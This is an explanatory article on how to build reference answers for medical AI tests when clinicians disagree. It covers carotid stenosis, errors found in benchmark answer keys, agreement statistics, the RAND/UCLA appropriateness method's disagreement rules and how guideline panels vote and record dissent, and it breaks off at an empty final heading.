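# Building reference answers for medical AI when clinical experts disagree

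## Clinical questions without an agreed answer

Carotid stenosis is a narrowing, caused by fatty deposits, of one of the two large neck arteries that supply the brain. It is called asymptomatic if that artery has not caused a stroke, a temporary stroke-like attack or a brief loss of vision in the past six months. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Controversies in the management of asymptomatic carotid stenosis* that 4.2% to 7.5% of people over 60 have a carotid artery narrowed by half or more. Everyone with asymptomatic stenosis should take medicines against clotting, cholesterol and high blood pressure, but experts disagree about whether to add a procedure. A surgeon can open the artery and remove the deposit (carotid endarterectomy), or a specialist can insert a stent, a mesh tube that holds the artery open. Either procedure may prevent a stroke years later but may also cause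 one within days.

Should this person have surgery, a stent or medicines alone? Zhou and colleagues call this question controversial, and the Society for Vascular Surgery's *Why CREST-2 Trial Results Should Inform, Not Replace, Clinical Judgment* (2026) describes the newest trial data as polarising among clinicians. The question is contested, meaning that informed clinicians or guideline bodies still disagree, or decline to recommend anything, after seeing the same evidence. Such questions are difficult for people who test medical AI, because a test needs a reference answer to compare with the model's.

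### Reference answers and their forms

Testers score a model's output against a reference answer, which may be a single answer or a set of acceptable answers. Reference answers take four main forms.

In a multiple-choice test, the writer marks one option as correct, and the model's score is the share of questions on which it picks that option. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this measure of accuracy as still standard for tests such as MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In this form, the carotid question would list surgery, stent and medicines, with one marked as correct.

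A model answer is text that experts have written or checked. In *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test, a language model grades each response for consistency with an expert-verified answer and for potential harm. The grader is instructed to ignore wording, length and style.

A rubric breaks a good answer into separate yes-or-no requirements, called rubric criteria. In OpenAI's HealthBench, clinicians write the criteria and a language model checks each response against them. *MedRealMM* (2026), which draws on Chinese online consultations, gives every criterion a weight between −20 and 20, so a response can lose points as well as gain them. Its criteria start from the reply the patient's own physician sent. Other physicians then revise or delete any criterion that fits only that reply, which leaves room for more than one acceptable answer.

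In expert rating, each expert judges answers against their own idea of a good answer, rather than a reference written beforehand. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practising US physicians compared answers from four AI systems in pairs, without knowing which system had produced each answer.

### When the reference answer is wrong or too sure

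All four forms depend on someone getting the answer right, and audits of existing tests give reason for doubt. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test built on hospital records, an emergency physician reviewed 241 audit records and rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. These ratings come from a single reviewer inside the project, but faulty reference answers also accounted for 63% of the cases in which the automatic grader wrongly failed a model's answer.

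In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. They estimate that at least 27% of its 1,047 test answers are wrong or impossible to compute. One item requires a sodium correction that applies only when blood sugar is high, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The reference answer is still a number, so a model gets full marks for producing that meaningless value and no credit for declining to calculate.

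Developers also reuse reference answers as rewards in training, so errors in those answers can affect the trained model. Ye and colleagues trained two identical copies of a small open model, one on the original answers and one on answers they had recomputed. On 50 items that physicians worked out themselves, the first copy averaged 38.4% late in training and the second averaged 51.9%. The team had chosen those items because the two sets of answers differed most on them. Across the wider test, marked against the recomputed answers, the gap was 8.7 points.

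A rubric can pass dangerous advice even when every line in it is correct, if no line covers the error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single clinical errors into otherwise unchanged responses and rescored them on three rubric-based tests. The most common result was a tie between the original and altered responses. In their leading example, a hundredfold overdose made no appreciable difference to the score. Dosage errors were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although clinical reviewers had agreed strongly that such errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

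A reference answer can also express more certainty than the evidence supports. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, wrote a test question from the published case of a young woman whose repeated pancreatitis stopped after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, for a use its label does not cover. The evidence is thin, so the fair answer is that the drug is effective with low certainty. When they ran the automated checks from an existing test, which treat the drug's official label as the authority, Google's Gemini model approved "ineffective" as the correct answer. Gemini chose the low-certainty answer when they attached the case report.

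The carotid question can also be given a single reference answer. If that answer is "surgery", a model that recommends an operation and omits the early risk of stroke gets full marks, while one that sets out all three options and asks about the patient's life expectancy fails. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, call this an "illusion of certainty" because a test that keeps only the majority view counts a finding reported by 6 of 10 experts the same as one reported by all 10.

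### Why informed clinicians disagree

Some clinical questions have no agreed answer because nobody has done the relevant study. The 2003 article *Clinical practice guidelines* noted that clear evidence supported only part of what guidelines recommend, and that a large part was based on opinion and preference. More recently, surgeons have begun placing stents in the carotid artery through a small cut just above the collarbone, but Zhou and colleagues note that large randomised trials comparing this method with medicines alone are still lacking. Two specialists who disagree about which is better are therefore both extrapolating from other evidence.

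Experts can also disagree when evidence is plentiful, because they interpret it differently. *Contemporaneous International Asthma Guidelines Present Differing Recommendations* examined guideline groups whose searches should have found nearly all the same studies. The groups cited different studies to support their recommendations, which the article attributes mainly to interpretation. Similarly, in the American Medical Association's *Rethinking stroke prevention for asymptomatic carotid disease*, one physician describes colleagues who read the latest carotid trial as favouring one procedure over the other, a comparison the trial never made, and others who focused on the limits of its design.

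Two doctors can also accept all the same figures and still disagree about treatment, because they weigh benefit and harm differently. NEJM Clinician summarises the older carotid trials as showing that patients could benefit in the long run if they accepted an early risk of stroke from the operation. *Treatment of carotid stenosis* similarly questions whether a stent's benefit over four years is worth the extra risk at the start. More data would make the figures more precise but would not settle that question. A woman who is the only carer for a disabled husband may refuse any added risk this month, while her neighbour, who watched a parent live for years after a severe stroke, may gladly accept it for the long-term benefit. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* adds that clinicians can misjudge which outcomes matter to patients, so a panel of doctors may agree on a weighting that the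 patient would reject.

Often a question has no agreed answer because it leaves out something about the patient. Sobreira and Lujan (2026), in *CREST-2 and ECST-2*, point out that two patients with 80% narrowing of a carotid artery may have entirely different prognoses, depending on factors such as the make-up of the deposit and the brain's reserve of blood flow. Given only "a 72-year-old with 80% narrowing", one clinician will picture a fit person with an unstable deposit and another a frail person with a stable one. Their disagreement reflects reducible uncertainty, which means uncertainty that more information about the case would remove.

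Finally, clinicians disagree with themselves. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, review a study of whether surgeons' opinions on the same cases changed over time. In 12 of the 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed. The review lists fatigue and time pressure among the causes. Consistency also depends on how difficult the case is. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who re-read a breast biopsy six months after their first report agreed with themselves on 92% of invasive cancers but on only 53% of benign samples with abnormal-looking cells. Training and a fixed cut-off can reduce this inconsistency considerably. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists who scored lung tumour samples on two separate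 days repeated their own verdict 95.9% of the time at one cut-off and 91.4% at another.

A test writer can rewrite a question that leaves out facts, or collect more ratings when a rater is inconsistent. Neither helps when the evidence does not exist or when people value the outcomes differently.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two raters, or two panels, give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it overstates the raters' reliability when one answer is much more common than the others. Two people who both say "acceptable" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if they haven't looked at the cases.

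Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the chance agreement, which is how often the two raters would coincide if each kept their own proportions of answers but dealt them out at random. Then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two panels judge whether a treatment is appropriate in each of 100 patient scenarios. Each panel judges the treatment inappropriate in 10 scenarios, and 6 of those are the same for both panels.

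| | Panel B: inappropriate | Panel B: not inappropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A: inappropriate | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Panel A: not inappropriate | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The panels give the same verdict on 6 + 86 = 92 of the 100 scenarios, so raw agreement is 92%. Chance agreement is (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.82, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Kappa is lower than raw agreement because the table has 14 scenarios that at least one panel called inappropriate, and both panels did so for only 6 of them. If each panel had called 50 scenarios inappropriate and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.84.

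Two questions can have similar rates of agreement but very different kappas. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists assessed 146 breast tissue images. They agreed on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment in 98.6% of images (kappa 0.651) and on whether it contained a tumour in 97.3% (kappa 0.942). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement on suitability and about 53% on tumours, which is why kappa was lower for suitability.

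Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling* sets out the Landis and Koch scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is near-perfect. These bands are a convention. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so two studies with different mixes of cases can report different kappas for equally careful raters.

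In its basic form kappa also treats a rating of 8 against 9 as no closer than 1 against 9. For numerical ratings researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

intraclass correlation = variance between cases / total variance

*Tumour budding in preoperative biopsy specimens is a useful prognostic index* reports a value of 0.677, which it interprets as 67.7% of the variation coming from differences between tumours. The rest comes from other sources, including the observers. Careful raters can still produce a low value if the cases are very similar, because there is then little variation between cases. Researchers can also estimate how much of the variation comes from the rater, as Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) did in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* for physicians who grade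 AI responses.

### Agreement without truth

None of these measures shows who is right. Two panels that had learned the same mistaken rule could reach a kappa of 1.

Kaul and Khurshid use HealthBench data to show that agreement between raters does not establish their accuracy. On 5,105 occasions, two clinicians and the model GPT-4.1 each judged whether an AI response was free of factual error, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. All three gave the same verdict 3,380 times. If those verdicts are correct and GPT-4.1 is wrong in every other case, the clinicians are 87.6% accurate and GPT-4.1 is 66.2% accurate. If GPT-4.1 is always right, its accuracy is 100% and the clinicians' is 78.5%. The agreement data fit both scenarios equally well, and both make the generous assumption that a unanimous verdict is never mistaken.

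Clinicians may also agree because they consulted the same guideline before writing their criteria, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. HealthBench Professional is a related test for conversations with medical professionals. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of actual practice, however, doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time.

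Experience does not reliably correct a mistake that clinicians share, because they see only the outcomes of the treatments they chose. A surgeon whose patients do well after carotid surgery never learns how those patients would have done on medication alone, and neither do colleagues who also choose surgery.

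## How the RAND/UCLA method rates treatments as uncertain

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to measure how often patients had procedures they did not need or missed procedures they did need. Randomised trials alone could not settle this, because many procedures lacked a good trial and existing trials rarely covered the full range of patients doctors see. The researchers therefore asked panels of experts to combine the evidence with their own judgement, one type of patient at a time. American panels rated several procedures, including carotid endarterectomy.

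In the RAND/UCLA method, a panel rates a treatment from 1 to 9 for specific patient scenarios, discusses the ratings and then rates again, without having to agree. A formula then classifies the treatment as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate for each scenario. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) is the standard account.

### From literature review to final rating

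The method starts with a literature review, so that every panellist has the same evidence. Where controlled trials are lacking, the review includes weaker studies such as case series. The review cannot fill gaps in the research, and parallel panels agreed less about hysterectomy than about heart procedures, for which the evidence was stronger.

Meanwhile, clinicians and researchers write the list of scenarios by combining symptoms, medical history and test results. One scenario for heart surgery describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased coronary arteries, a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test and low to moderate surgical risk. Past lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

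The scenarios are this detailed because two clinicians given only "a 72-year-old with 80% narrowing" may picture different patients. Patients within a scenario should be similar enough for one rating to fit them all, and the panel also receives written definitions of terms such as "high surgical risk". A Dutch team studying treatments for an enlarged prostate held an extra meeting to settle the scenarios before anyone rated them. Its panel then disagreed very little, even in the first round.

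The original panels had nine members, and Fitch and colleagues suggest between seven and fifteen. Medical societies usually nominate candidates. The mix of specialties affects the ratings, because doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it higher than doctors who do not. US cardiologists, who adapted the method for their own criteria, therefore give most seats to people who do not perform the main procedure under review (American College of Cardiology, *ACC Appropriate Use Criteria Methodology Update*, 2018). Fitch and colleagues also advise against choosing people with rigid views on the subject. This probably improves the meeting, but it may also exclude some of the disagreement the panel is meant to detect.

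Panellists do the first rating alone, at home, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. They judge whether a treatment is appropriate, meaning that its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing, exclusive of cost". A rating of 1 means the harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean either that the two are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. Panellists are instructed to imagine an average patient who sees an average physician in an average hospital.

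Some panels rate two procedures for the same scenario, such as a coronary stent and bypass surgery, and can find both appropriate, so "appropriate" does not mean "best" or "required". To decide whether a doctor must offer a procedure, the panel holds a further round on whether it is necessary. A reference answer of "the patient should have this operation" therefore overstates a rating of "appropriate".

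The panel then meets for a day or two. Each panellist receives a sheet that shows how many people gave each rating and which rating was their own, but not who gave the others. The moderator knows who gave each rating, but Fitch and colleagues advise against asking a lone dissenter to justify a rating in front of the group. A neutral question such as "What are your thoughts here?" gives that person a chance to explain.

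Discussion can show that panellists' ratings differ because of a misunderstanding or a mistake rather than a real clinical disagreement. Fitch and colleagues call this "artifactual" disagreement. For example, if "mild angina" covers two grades of chest pain and panellists have been thinking of different grades, the panel can split the scenario and rate each grade separately. Sometimes a tired panellist has circled the wrong number.

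After the discussion, panellists rate every scenario again on their own sheets, even if they have not changed their minds. These second ratings determine the final category. Panellists can still be confused at this stage. When Patel, Calhoon and colleagues revised the US criteria for coronary procedures in 2017, the second-round ratings were inconsistent, apparently because the layout of some tables had confused panellists. The team redesigned the tables and held a third round.

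Many online panels skip parts of this procedure. Of the 12 studies that Sparks and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels*, only five used the full process. Five of the 12 gave panellists no feedback between ratings, and six held no discussion or did not report one. Without a discussion, it is hard to know whether panellists who disagree hold different clinical opinions or read the scenario differently.

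### Why the panel does not have to agree

The RAND/UCLA method aims to find out whether experts agree, which is difficult if the procedure pushes them to agree. Fitch and colleagues therefore reject the label "consensus method", which is often applied to it. The method descends from the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s for forecasting. Delphi repeats a questionnaire until opinions converge or stop changing. Consensus conferences at the US National Institutes of Health went further and continued until participants agreed on a written statement.

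Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016) argue in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* that consensus conferences often produce a "lowest common denominator", because the final statement includes only what everyone will accept. Dominant members can also sway the group. RAND/UCLA panelists don't have to agree, so one can rate an operation 2 on the 9-point scale, meaning inappropriate, even after eight colleagues have argued for it.

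Coulter and colleagues note that ratings usually move closer together after the meeting. This could be because panellists have learned something or because they don't want to stand out, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. Fitch and colleagues think that a good moderator can largely control group pressure. If they are right, a split that remains after the second rating is fairly good evidence of a contested question, since the panellists have read the same review and heard each other's reasons. It can also show researchers where a new trial would be most useful.

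### From nine ratings to one category

The category depends on the median, which is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order, and on whether the panel disagreed:

- Appropriate: a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- Uncertain: a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.
- Inappropriate: a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.

Researchers have defined disagreement in several ways. Under the "classic" definition, a nine-member panel disagrees about a treatment if at least three members rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The panel agrees if no more than two ratings fall outside the three-point band (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median.

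A panel may neither agree nor disagree under these definitions. Suppose nine panelists give the ratings 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. Four ratings fall outside the 7–9 band, so the panel has not agreed, but nobody gave a low rating, so it has not disagreed. The median is 7, so the treatment counts as appropriate. A treatment with a median in the 7–9 band needs only the absence of disagreement to be rated appropriate, even though nearly half the panel may have had doubts.

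RAND researchers later restated the requirement for three people at each end as a statistical test. If 90% of all similar experts would rate a treatment 4 or higher, a panel of nine would include three or more low ratings only about 5% of the time, but two or more about 23% of the time. The researchers rejected the 90% assumption if the panel's result had less than a 10% chance of occurring under it, so three low ratings are enough to reject it and two are not. The same reasoning applies to high ratings.

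The disagreement rule is harder to apply to other panel sizes. European panels settled on a threshold of three members at each end of the scale for panels of 8 to 10, four for panels of 11 to 13 and five for panels of 14 to 16. Three people are 38% of a panel of eight but only 30% of a panel of ten, so within each size group, smaller panels are less likely to meet the threshold for disagreement. Panels with an even number of members can also have a median of 6.5, which most users count as appropriate. Fitch and colleagues say this choice favours physicians' autonomy.

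### The adjusted-range test

Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid developed a test that works for panels of any size. It measures the spread of the panel's middle ratings and compares it with a threshold called the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry (IPRAS).

Write P30 and P70 for the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. Then:

interpercentile range = P70 − P30

asymmetry index = distance between 5 and the midpoint of P30 and P70

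IPRAS = 2.35 + (1.5 × asymmetry index)

The panel disagrees if the interpercentile range is larger than the IPRAS.

The threshold is lowest when the ratings centre on 5, because even a moderate spread then reaches towards both ends of the scale. If they centre on 7, they have to spread much more widely before many of them fall at the harmful end. The researchers chose 2.35 and 1.5 because these values best reproduced the classic definition on real panel data.

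A percentile of nine ratings usually falls between two of them, and software packages differ in how they calculate its value. Fitch and colleagues say only that they used Microsoft Excel. Their worked examples fit a formula that puts percentile p at position p × (n − 1) + 1 in the ordered list, where p is written as a fraction and n is the number of panellists. On a panel of nine, the 30th percentile is at position 3.4, four-tenths of the way from the third rating to the fourth. The 70th is at position 6.6.

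### Three panels

Here are three invented panels of nine, with the figures that each test needs.

| Panel | Ratings | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | P30 to P70 | Range | IPRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all fives | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 to 5.0 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Evenly split | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 to 7.6 | 5.2 | 2.35 |
| Six against three | 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4.6 to 7.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

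The panel whose members all chose 5 has a median of 5, so the treatment is rated uncertain, and neither test finds disagreement. The evenly split panel has the same median and therefore the same rating, but both tests find disagreement because four members think the treatment does more harm than good and four think the opposite.

An uncertain rating can therefore mean that experts agree the decision is close or that they hold opposing views. A patient would probably want to know which. After the panel of fives, a doctor can say that the options look about equally good. Only one of the split panel's nine members thought the decision was close, so in that case the doctor should say that specialists disagree and that a second opinion might well be different.

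The tests give different results for the panel that split six against three. Three members gave low ratings and six gave high ones, which counts as disagreement under the classic rule, so the treatment is rated uncertain despite its median of 7. For the adjusted-range test, P30 is 3 + (0.4 × 4) = 4.6 and P70 is 7 + (0.6 × 1) = 7.6, so the range is 3.0. The midpoint is 6.1, which is 1.1 from 5, so the IPRAS is 2.35 + (1.5 × 1.1) = 4.0. Because the range is smaller than the IPRAS, the ratings don't count as disagreement under this test, and the treatment is rated appropriate.

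That result also depends on the percentile convention, so a research team could change a treatment's category by choosing a different spreadsheet function. Another common convention puts percentile p at position p × (n + 1), which here gives exactly the third and seventh ratings, 3 and 8. The range becomes 5 and the IPRAS 3.1, so the panel now counts as disagreeing.

Fitch and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which eight members of a twelve-person panel rated a treatment 1 to 3 and four rated it 7 or 8. This counts as disagreement under the classic rule but not under the adjusted-range test, since the range of 3.5 is below the threshold of 3.78. Fitch and colleagues prefer the adjusted-range result because two-thirds of the panel gave low ratings.

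In the other example, six of the twelve panel members gave low ratings, four gave a 6 and two gave higher ratings. This is not disagreement under the classic rule, because a 6 does not count as a high rating. It is disagreement under the adjusted-range test, because the interpercentile range of 3.7 exceeds the threshold of 3.63. The median is 4.5, so the treatment is uncertain under either rule.

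In the first trials, the two rules differed on only 96 of 5,566 scenarios (1.7%) from six data sets. But the Madrid researchers had tuned their formula to match the classic rule, so the low rate does not show that either rule identifies what clinicians would call a disagreement.

The adjusted-range test is less sensitive to small changes at the edge of a band. If one member of the six-against-three panel moved from a 3 to a 4, the classic rule would no longer find disagreement, and the treatment would go from uncertain to appropriate. The interpercentile range would fall only from 3.0 to 2.4. But the classic rule registers a one-third minority. If three experts out of nine think an operation does more harm than good, that is worth recording in a reference answer, even if the formula finds no disagreement.

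### What the category leaves out

A published list that gives only the label "uncertain" doesn't show the panel's median or whether the panel was split. All three panels above could have this label, although two-thirds of one panel favoured the treatment. A model that calls the decision evenly balanced would match the label for all three, but it would correctly describe only the panel of fives.

Publishing the number of people who gave each rating solves much of this. The American College of Radiology's *Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* publishes these counts for scans of patients who may have a blood clot in the lung. For patients with low or intermediate risk and a negative blood test, a chest scan without contrast dye falls in the category "usually not appropriate", with a median rating of 2. Of the 18 ratings, eight were 1, four were 2 and two were 3, with one each of 4, 5, 6 and 9. A reader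 who saw only the category would not know that someone had rated the scan a 9.

Even the full count does not show why panel members chose their ratings. That 9 might be deliberate disagreement or a recording mistake. Nine 5s might come from members who weighed good evidence and found the benefits and harms equal, or from members who had no evidence to judge by. A European panel on coronary procedures therefore asked its members to rate the quality of the evidence beside each rating, so that a reader could tell whether the benefits and harms were closely balanced or had not been studied.

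### From "uncertain" to "may be appropriate"

The American College of Cardiology (2013) replaced "uncertain" with "may be appropriate" and "inappropriate" with "rarely appropriate". It had used the RAND/UCLA method since 2005 for its appropriate use criteria, which rate heart procedures and scans. The college said people often misinterpreted the old terms. It also wanted to leave room for physicians' judgement and warned against applying inflexible rules to individual patients.

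Healio's *A Question of Appropriateness* (2014) describes cardiologists' more practical complaints. Many who performed coronary procedures felt that the old labels made their work look unethical, and insurers had refused to pay for procedures rated "uncertain". Christopher White, a cardiologist in New Orleans, hoped the new wording would make it harder for insurers to refuse payment. White blamed the old terms on the RAND procedure, which he described as experts debating until they "finally agree". Fitch and colleagues, however, say that the experts do not have to agree.

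The old label, "uncertain", at least showed that something was unknown. *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Utilization and Appropriateness across the United States* explains that cardiologists used it when they needed more research or more information about the patient to classify a procedure. Missing patient information is reducible uncertainty because a doctor can ask for it the same day, whereas the research may take ten years.

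The definition of "may be appropriate" is even broader. It applies when the evidence varies, when experts' agreement varies, when doctors' experience suggests a benefit that nobody has studied, or when patients in the scenario differ. Lloyd Klein, a cardiologist at Rush Medical College, objected in Healio's article that plentiful but conflicting data are completely different from no data, yet both lead to a score of 4, 5 or 6. Klein also thought the softer terms defeated the criteria's purpose of identifying procedures that doctors should not perform.

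Klein is right about the scores, but a 5 already had two meanings in the original method. Changing "uncertain" to "may be appropriate" made a label that described the state of knowledge sound like cautious permission. A model trained or tested on the new label could learn that a procedure is acceptable when the panel was deeply divided about it.

The new name did not end the argument over payment either. Discussing a new set of criteria in Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2013), Michael Wolk said insurers should pay for procedures rated "may be appropriate" in the suitable scenario. Patel and colleagues later wrote that nobody should use the criteria to decide payment for individual patients. They also put each panellist's anonymised scores in an online appendix, so readers can still check there whether a panel was split.

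### Marking disagreement with a 5

The American College of Radiology has a separate label for disagreement. According to its *Rating Round Information* (2021), "may be appropriate" covers balanced or unclear benefits and risks, contradictory evidence, and scenarios that contain unusual groups of patients. It also covers cases where the panel's ratings are too far from the median, but these get the label "may be appropriate (disagreement)" and a rating of 5. The College says the separate label makes the panel's recommendation more transparent.

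The label distinguishes a split panel from one whose members all chose 5, but the number doesn't, because the 5 replaces the split panel's own median. If the radiologists' rule counted the six-against-three panel as a disagreement, its median of 7 would become a 5, and a data set that copied only the numbers would lose both the split and the direction in which most members leaned. One multiple-choice set built from these criteria, Hugging Face's *acr appro criteria MCQA TTV*, keeps the labels and offers "may be appropriate" and "may be appropriate (disagreement)" as separate answers. The correct choice between them depends on how the panel voted as well as on whether the scan is useful.

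Penn Medicine's *Appropriateness Rating Process* (2018) cites the RAND/UCLA manual and uses the same label and the same rating of 5 in its imaging criteria, but it defines disagreement differently. It applies the label when most panel members' ratings differ from the median. Read literally, this rule would cover a panel that rated a scan 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9. Seven of those nine ratings differ from the median of 8, even though every member considered the scan appropriate.

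### Same manual, different cut-offs

Penn's wording is one of many variations. The makers of NOHARM, a safety test for medical AI, have also adapted the nine-point scale. Even users who keep the original category names may apply different rules, and the manual lists several early definitions of disagreement. Coulter and colleagues describe one that requires only a single 1 and a single 9, and another that requires one rating in the lowest band and one in the highest. With ratings of 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, the classic rule finds agreement and the treatment is appropriate. If disagreement requires only one rating in each outer band, the single 3 makes the treatment uncertain.

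A stricter definition of "appropriate" can have a large effect on the results. Fons-Martinez, Ferrer-Albero and Diez-Domingo (2021), in *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations for improving understanding*, asked 14 people to rate 53 recommendations about obtaining consent from volunteers in clinical studies. They used the manual's definitions, except that a recommendation needed positive agreement to count as appropriate, so at most four of the 14 ratings could be outside the band that contained the median. Eleven recommendations were uncertain under this rule, whereas all 53 would have been appropriate under the original rule, which requires only the absence of disagreement.

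Fons-Martinez and colleagues made the change for a good reason, to give the panel more recommendations to discuss and improve. They reported both the change and the result under the original rule. If researchers report only that they used the RAND/UCLA method, readers cannot tell whether "uncertain" means that a third of the panel opposed the treatment or that one person did. A test writer who takes reference answers from several such studies would need the original ratings to apply the same rule to all of them.

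## How guideline bodies record weak evidence and dissent

A panellist who rates a treatment 5 on the RAND/UCLA scale may think its benefits and harms are about equal, or may be unable to judge. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which many guideline bodies use, helps separate these two meanings. A GRADE panel rates how certain the evidence is separately from how strongly it recommends the treatment.

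### From certainty to strength

Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. For example, the evidence that an operation prevents strokes may be rated higher than the evidence that it prolongs life. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on food allergy in children, lists the reasons for changing the starting rating. Reviewers subtract one or two levels for each serious problem: bias, conflicting results, indirect evidence (for example, from a different kind of patient), imprecise estimates or unpublished studies. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining bias would probably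 have hidden the effect.

The panel then works through a table called an evidence-to-decision framework. Its rows cover the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, what patients value, cost, fairness, acceptability and feasibility. Finally, the panel recommends for or against the treatment and labels the recommendation strong or conditional (some guidelines use "weak" instead of "conditional").

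The certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation usually go together. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) advises panels to generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and to make conditional ones when it is low, except in special circumstances. Panels may also make a conditional recommendation when the evidence is good but patients may weigh the same benefits and harms differently. Readers therefore need the certainty rating to tell whether a conditional recommendation reflects weak evidence or differences among patients.

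A conditional recommendation requires more work from the clinician than a strong one. *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* explains that most informed people would choose the recommended option but a substantial number would not. The clinician should accept that different choices suit different patients and take time to help each one decide.

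The European Stroke Organisation's carotid guideline makes a weak recommendation, based on very low-certainty evidence, against stents as a routine alternative to medicines alone, according to *Update On International Guidelines for Asymptomatic Carotid Disease* (AbuRahma, 2025). A reference answer of "do not place a stent" would turn this into a prohibition. A fairer answer would advise against routine stenting, mention how poor the evidence is and allow for patients who have reasons to choose a stent.

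### How panels vote

When a panel cannot agree by discussion, it may vote with the GRADE grid, a ballot with five options: strong recommendation for, weak recommendation for, no recommendation, weak recommendation against, and strong recommendation against. In the guideline on inherited bowel cancer, *Japanese Society for Cancer of the Colon and Rectum (JSCCR) guidelines 2020*, representatives of patients and families also voted, and an option was adopted if it won about 70% of the first vote.

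Other panels count votes differently. Suppose 20 people vote on a treatment: 7 strong for, 8 weak for, 1 in the middle, 3 weak against and 1 strong against. *A protocol of Chinese expert consensuses for the management of health risk* requires at least 50% of the panel to support a recommendation and less than 20% to prefer the alternative. Exactly 20% are against, so the panel makes no recommendation. *Protocol for a clinical practice guideline on acupuncture for chronic non-specific low back pain* requires either more than half the votes for a single option or more than 70% on one side. Since 75% are in favour, the same votes produce a weak recommendation for the treatment. If one of the four opponents moved to the middle, the first rule would also produce a weak recommendation.

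The acupuncture panel can vote up to three times, with staff revising the text after each failed vote. If the guideline prints only the last vote, readers can't tell whether panellists changed their minds or staff softened the wording.

Votes can determine the wording of a recommendation. In the 2026 Asia-Pacific consensus on stomach cancer, *Screening strategies for the early detection of non-cardia gastric cancer*, a statement needs 80% agreement to pass. It begins "we recommend" if at least 80% of panellists strongly agree, and "we suggest" if fewer do. In a standard GRADE guideline, "we suggest" instead marks a conditional recommendation, which rests on the evidence and on what patients value. A test writer who treated "we suggest" as equivalent in both would be mixing different kinds of information.

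Guideline bodies also differ in how they record minority views. The Asia-Pacific panel publishes the full vote on each question. *German guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of squamous-cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma*, on cancer of the oesophagus, labels each vote by its level of agreement: strong consensus above 95%, consensus above 75%, majority consensus above 50% and dissent below that. Readers can tell from these labels roughly how large a minority was, but not why it disagreed.

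The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care for people without symptoms, records much less about dissent. Its procedure manual requires two-thirds of current members to vote for a recommendation. The task force allows no minority reports, and its minutes give the result but not the number of votes on each side. With 16 members, 11 votes are enough, so five members could oppose a recommendation without the published record showing it.

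### A small benefit or an unknown one

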